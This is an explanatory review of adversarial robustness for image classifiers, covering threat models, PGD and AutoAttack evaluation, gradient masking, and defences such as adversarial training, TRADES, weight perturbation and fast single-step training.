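# Adversarial training, robust training data and their combination as defences for vision models

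## What does robustness mean for a vision model, and how is it tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For vision models, the change is often too small for a person to notice, yet the model may label a photograph of a cat as a truck. Some researchers have tried to remove this weakness by altering the images a model learns from. Others alter the training procedure, most often through adversarial training, in which an attack changes the images anew at every training step. A few do both. Comparing these defences requires a common measure of robustness, but many published measurements have turned out to be wrong, nearly always because they overstated how robust the defence was.

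### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up an image and returns a label. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, contains photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, each pixel with a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers per image. It computes one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and picks the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

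Training also requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class $y$. This loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, each measuring how fast the loss rises when one number changes a little. Standard training computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixel values to change the image so that the loss increases.

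In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a single uphill step on each image.

### What the attacker may do and know

An attacker who can change an image without limit can always change the model's label, for example by replacing the cat with a real truck. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claim without a threat model is unscientific because no experiment could contradict it.

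For images, the limit is usually set on a norm, which measures the size of the difference between the original and the altered image. The maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$) is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that the threat model allows. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up to compare defences under fixed conditions, established the customary budgets. These are 8/255 in the maximum norm or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the maximum norm for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

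Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a mid-grey of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Most people would not notice the difference without the original beside it, and might not even then. Carlini and colleagues note that a budget of 0.2 (51 steps) makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey.

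The two norms allow different changes to an image. Under a Euclidean limit of 0.5, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally can move each by little more than two steps out of 255. An attacker who changes only one value can move it by half its range, which the maximum norm limit of 8/255 forbids. Moving every value by the eight steps that the maximum norm allows gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, over three times the Euclidean limit. A model can resist one kind of change and fail against the other, so a robustness score is incomplete without its norm.

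*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks with a budget of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the altered images. This matters for anyone who can put a detector in front of a model. It is a weaker objection to using such budgets to measure robustness, since an attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it too. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. They do not claim that withstanding the small changes guarantees any further robustness.

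A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output, which is either the scores for all classes or just the winning label. Alternatively, they can build adversarial examples on a similar model and hope that these also fool the target. Researchers mostly assume a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Weights can leak, and a defence that depends on their secrecy offers little protection once they do.

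An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a label the attacker chose beforehand. Robust-accuracy scores normally count any wrong label as an error. However, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks in the ImageNet tests for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, because they considered mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman a minor error.

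### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and PGD

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share that it classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can compute that for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient method is known. Researchers instead report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. This is an upper bound, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists for some share of the images, though this bound is often well below the model's actual robustness.

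A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained MNIST network against three attacks. It classified 95.6% of test images correctly under a one-step attack, 93.2% under a 40-step attack, and 89.3% under an attack that took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

The multi-step attack here is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation; an attacker climbs.) For the maximum norm, one update reads

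$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ projects an image that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it.

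On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, both on the 0-to-255 scale. If one of an image's 3,072 numbers is originally 120, the attack must therefore keep it between 112 and 128. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, say 125 for this number. It runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works back to the slope at this number. If the slope is positive, the sign function discards its size and keeps the +1, so the number moves up by the full step to 127. This is within the range, so the projection leaves it alone. If the slope is still positive at the next step, the number rises to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. A negative slope at that step would instead have moved it from 127 to 125. All 3,072 numbers move at once, each according to the sign of its own slope, and the attack then computes a new gradient at the changed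 image. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven of these steps and tested with twenty.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version of PGD, with a single move of size ε from the original image. It takes little compute but works badly where the loss surface bends, because the slope at the starting point is then a poor predictor of the slope at the edge of the budget. For the Euclidean norm, PGD uses the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens the whole change to length ε if it is longer. The attack also applies to larger systems, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same update to describe attacks on their image input.

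### AutoAttack

Whoever runs PGD must choose its settings, and that person is often the inventor of the defence being tested. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. It proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune.

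The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It searches broadly at first, with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, and checks its progress at set points during 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size to narrow the search and resumes from the best image so far.

The second attack is the same algorithm with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

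$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - r}{a - b}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $r$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, so the numerator is the margin by which the correct class leads. The denominator is the gap between the highest logit overall, $a$, and the third-highest, $b$. The value lies between −1 and 0 while the classification is right and becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest logit.

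The DLR loss uses a ratio because cross-entropy is sensitive to the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 leaves its decisions unchanged, because the order of the scores stays the same, but it changes the probabilities. With three classes and logits of 6, 4 and 1, the top class gets a probability of about 0.88. With logits of 600, 400 and 100, the computer rounds that probability to exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero, and an attack that follows the gradient cannot make progress. The DLR loss is −(6−4)/(6−1) = −0.4 in the first case and −(600−400)/(600−100) = −0.4 in the second, since the factor of 100 cancels. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the DLR loss unchanged, because both parts of the fraction are differences.

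One CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy fell to 79.67% under Croce and Hein's cross-entropy attack and to 41.16% under the DLR attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, with a slightly different denominator, and runs it against each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

The third attack is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019) described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. FAB searches for the adversarial example closest to the original image, whereas PGD searches for any adversarial example within the budget. FAB approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface, projects the image onto that surface, and pulls the result towards the original to keep the change small. It has no step size to set, and rescaling the logits does not affect it.

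The last attack in AutoAttack, Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses only the class scores and needs no gradients. The maximum-norm version starts by adding thin vertical stripes to the image. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts the colours inside it as far from the original as the limit allows, and keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to the other classes. The squares shrink as the search goes on. AutoAttack gives it 5,000 tries per image. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it reduced accuracy below the reported figure for all nine models that Croce and Hein tested.

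An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly and gets image 10 wrong before anyone attacks it. Its clean accuracy is 90%. Now let each attack loose on the other nine:

| Attack | Images it fools | Robust accuracy against this attack alone | Images still standing after this and the earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
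| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| FAB | 3, 4, 5 | 60% | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Square Attack | 3, 6 | 70% | 7, 8, 9 |

The robust accuracy is 30%, although no single attack pushed it below 50%. An average over the attacks would give 60%, a figure that describes no attacker, since a real one would use whichever method worked on the image at hand. A fifth attack could remove image 7 from the last column, but it could never put image 6 back. Adding attacks can only lower the score or leave it where it is. (In practice AutoAttack saves time by running each attack only on the images that have survived so far.)

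### Gradient masking

Three of the four attacks follow gradients, but a model's gradients can fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist. This is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and they found three causes. A step without a usable slope, such as rounding the pixel values, leaves the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness at test time makes the gradient differ between runs. A very long chain of computation can make the gradient vanish or explode.

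Attackers can get around each form of gradient masking. They can run the rounding step unchanged but treat it as a smooth function when computing gradients. They can handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and a long chain of computation by rewriting the problem in variables that avoid it. Masking therefore makes attacks somewhat harder to design but leaves the model about as fragile as before.

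Athalye and colleagues listed behaviours that give masking away. All of them are cases of a weaker attack doing better than a stronger one, or of extra freedom bringing the attacker no gain:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack, which uses no gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box attack that does.
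- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. At that point an attacker could swap in another picture altogether, so the attack must be broken.
- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed.
- A larger budget brings no more successes.

In a sound evaluation, accuracy falls as the attacker takes more steps or knows more about the model. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Seven-step PGD examples built on a separately trained copy of the network were much less effective, leaving accuracy at 64.2%.

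Passing these checks does not rule out gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking show none of them. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

RobustBench has turned the second sign into an automatic warning, which appears whenever Square Attack lowers the score more than 0.2 percentage points below the gradient-based attacks' result. It would appear in the ten-image example because of image 6. The warning came from the case of a model whose own paper reported a score of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and Square Attack caused an unusually large share of the drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the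 score fell to 7.4%.

That last move is a simple adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any evaluation and think tests without them have very limited value. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a replacement for adaptive attacks. Stronger attacks also exist. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports one that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

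### The 2020 re-test

AutoAttack is meant as a minimum test, but it showed that many published robustness figures were too high. Croce and Hein ran it, with the same settings throughout, on more than 50 models from 35 papers, nearly all from recent leading conferences. They could compare 49 models without random components against the original papers, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy for 48 of them. Thirteen fell by more than 10 percentage points, and eight of those by more than 30. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original paper's, which had already used PGD with 180 restarts. All nine scores for randomised defences also fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

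The falls in accuracy varied widely. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 fell from 62.5% to 59.53%, while an MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. Several defences reported to beat Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training scored well below it, and the most robust models in the re-test were mostly variants of it. Six years later, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, still call adversarial training the most effective defence in practice.

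Carelessness does not fully explain the failures, since some of the failed papers had tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' published advice on evaluation. It is hard for researchers to try their best to break their own defence. A robust accuracy measured only with PGD, whatever its date, is best treated as unconfirmed. AutoAttack remains the usual first test in 2026 and, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), is the standard tool of RobustBench.

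### Where a defence makes its change

Defences also differ in what they alter. A data-level defence changes only the training data, so anyone can train a network on the modified dataset in the standard way. A model-level defence changes the architecture, how the weights are trained, or the computation at test time. A joint defence changes both the data and how the weights are trained, for instance by collecting or generating extra images and then training adversarially on them.

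This report classes adversarial training as a model-level defence because the altered images it trains on depend on the network's current weights. Training sets the weights to minimise the loss under the worst change the attack can find, and that change shifts as the weights do, so there is no finished dataset to save and share. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead classes it as a data-based defence, a kind of data augmentation, which is understandable because the network does learn from altered images. In practice, a defence is in the data if someone else can download the images, train on them without running an attack, and get a robust network.

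All three kinds of defence are tested the same way, because a white-box attacker works on the finished network, however it was trained. Data-level defences are in one respect the easiest to test. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, randomness at test time, or an optimisation loop inside the network, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. An ordinary network trained on unusual images has none of these features, so AutoAttack can be run on it as it is, though its gradients may still be misleading.

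It is hard to tell what produced a good RobustBench score. The leaderboard marks entries that used extra data, which Croce and colleagues say gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. Entries also differ in architecture and training budget, and some rely on large synthetic datasets. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that the leaderboard therefore cannot isolate the training algorithm's contribution. Separating the effect of the data from that of the training requires experiments that vary one at a time while holding the network, budget and attack fixed.

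## How does adversarial training make a network robust?

Standard training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

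Here $\delta$ is the change added to the image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The inner maximum is an attack on one image with the weights held fixed. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it.

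Minimising a worst-case loss goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained networks on an equal mix of clean images and images attacked with FGSM. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner maximum, and their networks withstood multi-step attacks that defeated networks trained with FGSM.

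### The training loop

One round of the procedure goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD from there to raise the loss (seven steps on CIFAR-10).
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, using the original, correct labels.
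5. Take one downhill step in the weights, discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

When an image comes round again, the network has different weights, and the attack on it starts afresh.

The gradient in step 4 does not account for the fact that changing the weights also changes which altered image is the worst one. By Danskin's theorem, this omission is harmless if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A single run therefore seems to reach about as high a loss as gradient-based attacks can find, although they could all still miss a rare point with a much higher loss.

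The network also has to be large enough. A robust classifier has to separate whole boxes around the training images rather than just the images themselves, which usually takes a boundary with a more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they learned the task well under standard training.

### The linear case

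For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the classifier compute the score $w^\top x + b$ and predict its sign. The margin $m = y(w^\top x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, falls as the margin grows. An attacker who adds $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each term of this sum is separate, and with $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ the most harmful choice is $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$, which contributes $-\varepsilon|w_i|$. The worst possible margin is therefore

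$$m_{\text{worst}} = y(w^\top x + b) - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

FGSM finds this worst case exactly, because the slope of a linear score is the same everywhere. Adversarial training then amounts to minimising $\log(1+e^{-m_{\text{worst}}})$ directly, without running an attack. Each weight lowers the worst-case margin by ε times its absolute size, so it helps only if it adds more than that to the margin on the unperturbed input.

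Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean images. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate was 99%.

The sum of absolute weights also appears in L1 weight decay, which adds it to the loss to keep weights small. Adversarial training puts the sum inside the loss function, so it stops mattering for images that the model already classifies with a comfortable margin, whereas weight decay continues to penalise the weights. In a larger MNIST network, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training at ε = 0.25, but even an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer kept training error above 5%. The difference is smaller early in training. *Adversarial Training Versus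 Weight Decay* (2018) points out that while a model fits its data poorly, the loss is nearly linear in the margin, so the adversarial penalty behaves as if it were added to the loss.

Random noise of the same size is a poor substitute for an attack during training, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the error rate under FGSM was 89.4% for an undefended network, 86.2% and 90.4% for two networks trained with different kinds of random noise, and 17.9% for an adversarially trained network.

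### One strong feature against 900 weak ones

The same penalty determines which patterns in the data a classifier uses. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an artificial dataset. Each item has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each item also has many weak features, for example 900, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a variance of 1.

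A single weak feature is almost useless because its standard deviation is ten times its mean. Averaging all 900 keeps the mean at 0.1 but reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.033$. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with a budget of 0.2 in the maximum norm can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. The mean becomes −0.1, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps its sign and still matches the label 95% of the time.

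Training favours whichever classifier has the lower hinge loss when both sets of weights are scaled to a Euclidean length of 1. The hinge loss is $1-m$ when the margin $m$ is below 1 and zero otherwise.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 | Loss on clean data | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.008 | 4.00 |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.30 |

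Standard training minimises the loss on clean data, which favours the weak features. (A mixture that relies mainly on them gives a slightly lower loss than the weak features alone, but its robust accuracy is also below 1%.) Adversarial training minimises the loss under attack. A weight of size $u$ on a weak feature adds at most $0.1u$ to the average margin, but the attack subtracts $0.2u$, so the best choice is to drop all 900 weak features. The strong feature adds 0.9 per unit of weight and the attack subtracts only 0.2, so it is kept.

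Tsipras and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training gives 95% for both. Their proof needs 1,600 weak features when each has a mean of 0.1, somewhat more than this example has, but the losses above lead to the same choice.

No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this dataset. Take an item with label +1 and a strong feature of +1. After the attack, its weak features look exactly like those of an item labelled −1. The clean data also contain items with this combination of features, namely those labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with very high clean accuracy must label most of these −1, so it will also label most of the attacked items −1, which is wrong. Robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate, so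 a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof applies only to data built this way, and such a choice may not be necessary with real photographs. But the example suggests another way to get the robust classifier, which is to delete the 900 weak features from the dataset and then train in the standard way. Tsipras and colleagues did something similar with a linear model on MNIST. They kept only the pixels that correlated relatively well with the label, and the model became robust without any attack during training.

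### Why the attack must follow the weights

In the artificial dataset, running the attack once and training on the saved results produces a classifier that fails on clean data, although it takes much less compute than repeating the attack at every step. Suppose someone attacks the classifier that averages the weak features, saves the shifted items with their correct labels, and runs standard training on the saved set. The weak features in that set have a mean of −0.1 times the label, so training gives them negative weights. The resulting classifier scores 99.9% on the saved items and 0.1% on clean data. A fresh attack would have pushed the features the other way as soon as the weights changed sign, so neither positive nor negative weights would have helped.

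Adding clean copies to the saved set would fix the problem in this linear example, because the two shifts cancel out, but deep networks have far more patterns to switch to. Mądry and colleagues note that training on adversarial examples made with other, similar networks does not protect against a white-box attacker, since PGD still reliably finds adversarial examples for the trained network.

Saved adversarial examples also become less effective as the weights change. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 86.0% of images when the attack came from a copy with standard training, and 45.8% under PGD on the network itself. So by the end of training, examples saved from a standard network would have been little harder than clean images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that two earlier studies severely underestimated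 the loss because they reused old adversarial examples after changing a network's weights.

The attack must be updated as the network changes, but it can lag one step behind with little harm. "Free" adversarial training, an earlier attempt to reduce computation, uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It repeats this several times on the same batch, so the perturbation is always one update behind the weights. It still reached 46.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

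### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong unattacked. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change carries them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

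$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, $D$ measures how much the network's output probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one, and β sets the weight of this term. The attack therefore looks for the image on which the output differs most, regardless of the label. It has to start with a tiny random perturbation because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image. Since the second term uses no labels, TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images.

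Zhang and colleagues varied β for a ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. At β = 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 26.53%. At β = 1 they were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at β = 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 therefore added about 18 points of robust accuracy and lost about four of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only about six and lost about five. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy stayed above 99% at every setting in the same range.

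With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, against 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same kind of attack. The gap in robust accuracy was much smaller when *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* later compared the two methods on the same architecture, a WideResNet-34-10, using the best checkpoint from each training run. Under AutoAttack, plain adversarial training reached 52.60% and TRADES 53.08%. A third variant, MART, which gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies, was two points more accurate than TRADES under PGD but two points less accurate under AutoAttack.

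All these methods reduce clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary photographs. Mądry and colleagues' wide network scored 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The loss depends partly on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, particularly on MNIST. As they added examples, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss.

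### Robust overfitting and flatter loss surfaces

The best checkpoint mattered in that comparison because adversarially trained networks get worse if training goes on too long. Standard networks can usually train to almost zero training error without much harm to test accuracy. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that in adversarial training, the loss on attacked test images starts to rise after a certain point while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, a problem called robust overfitting. Stopping early lowered the robust test error of one CIFAR-10 model from 31.1% to 28.4% at a Euclidean budget of 128/255. With early stopping alone, the original PGD training matched the best later methods, which suggests that some apparent progress in training objectives had come from avoiding overfitting.

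The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images can be very large. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a ResNet-18 variant was adversarially trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). Its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end, it withstood PGD on 84% of its training images but only 43% of the test images. With standard training, the gap in clean accuracy is always below ten points.

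As this gap widened, the loss surface around the weights became sharper, so small changes to the weights raised the adversarial loss more. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) therefore attacks the weights as well as the images. After the usual attack on a batch, it moves the weights one step in the direction that increases the loss, changing each layer by at most a set fraction of its weights' norm (0.5% in the main experiments). It computes the training gradient at these perturbed weights, then restores the original weights and applies the gradient to them. This adds about 8% to the training time.

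Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) raised robust accuracy under PGD from 44.44% to 54.73% at the final epoch. In a separate run that compared best checkpoints, it raised accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39%. The larger gain at the final epoch fits the finding of *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, and that large weight perturbations reduce robustness. Early stopping brings most of the same benefit without extra computation. AWP still did better than early stopping alone, whereas weight decay and two common forms of data augmentation, mixup and cutout, did not. Under AutoAttack, AWP raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.60% to 54.04% and that of TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%. Clean accuracy fell by half a point in the first case and rose by 0.7 points in the second.

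It is less clear whether flatness itself produces the robustness. The early-stopped model had the flattest surface of all the methods compared but not the highest robust accuracy, because it had not yet learned to withstand attacks on many of its training images. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation function bends. This function is the simple curve that each unit applies to its input. Under TRADES and two newer methods, AutoAttack accuracy peaked when the curve bent moderately, and the loss surface was flattest in the same range. This is further evidence that flatness and robustness are correlated, but they trained each setting only once, and a moderate bend could also help for reasons other than flatness.

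### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Seven steps of PGD need seven forward and backward passes before the pass that updates the weights, so each round takes about eight times as much computation as in standard training. Zhang and colleagues put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to FGSM, which needs only one extra pass, and added a random start and techniques from a competition in fast training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

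| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

A shorter run reached 45% in six minutes, whereas Mądry and colleagues' training had taken about 80 hours. Most of that speedup came from fast-training techniques rather than from FGSM. With the same techniques, seven-step PGD took 69 minutes and was over four points more robust than the best FGSM run. Using a single step instead of seven made training another five to six times faster, with a modest loss of robustness.

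The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, robust accuracy against PGD falls to almost zero, while accuracy against FGSM rises sharply and can exceed clean accuracy. Training has distorted the network's loss surface so that FGSM's single step ends at an input the network still classifies correctly. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255, although a smaller step should be easier to withstand.

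Wong and colleagues thought that FGSM failed without a random start because the network overfitted to a narrow set of perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter on average, since FGSM's straight-line approximation works better over short distances. This fits the results in the table. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM from the original image moves every pixel value by the full 8/255. With a random start and a step of 8/255, the value ends up 6/255 from the original on average after projection. A step of 10/255 raises this to nearly 7/255. A step of 16/255 always moves the value to the edge of the budget, and training collapses again. These numbers don't rule out the first explanation, though, since perturbations that all end at the edge are also less varied.

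The random start is at best a partial remedy. At 16/255, FGSM training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that in longer runs on CIFAR-10, the random start only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and ended up robust, whereas one trained with a random start but without switching to PGD collapsed after around 15,000 batches.

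Newer methods try to prevent the collapse by adjusting the attack as training goes on. SORA ("Second-Order Adaptive") starts from a random point, computes the gradient $g$ there, and moves each pixel value along the sign of its slope by a random amount between zero and a ceiling. It then compares $g$ with $g'$, the gradient at the attacked image, which comes almost free with the weight update:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{sgn}(g)^\top g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-r}\right)$$

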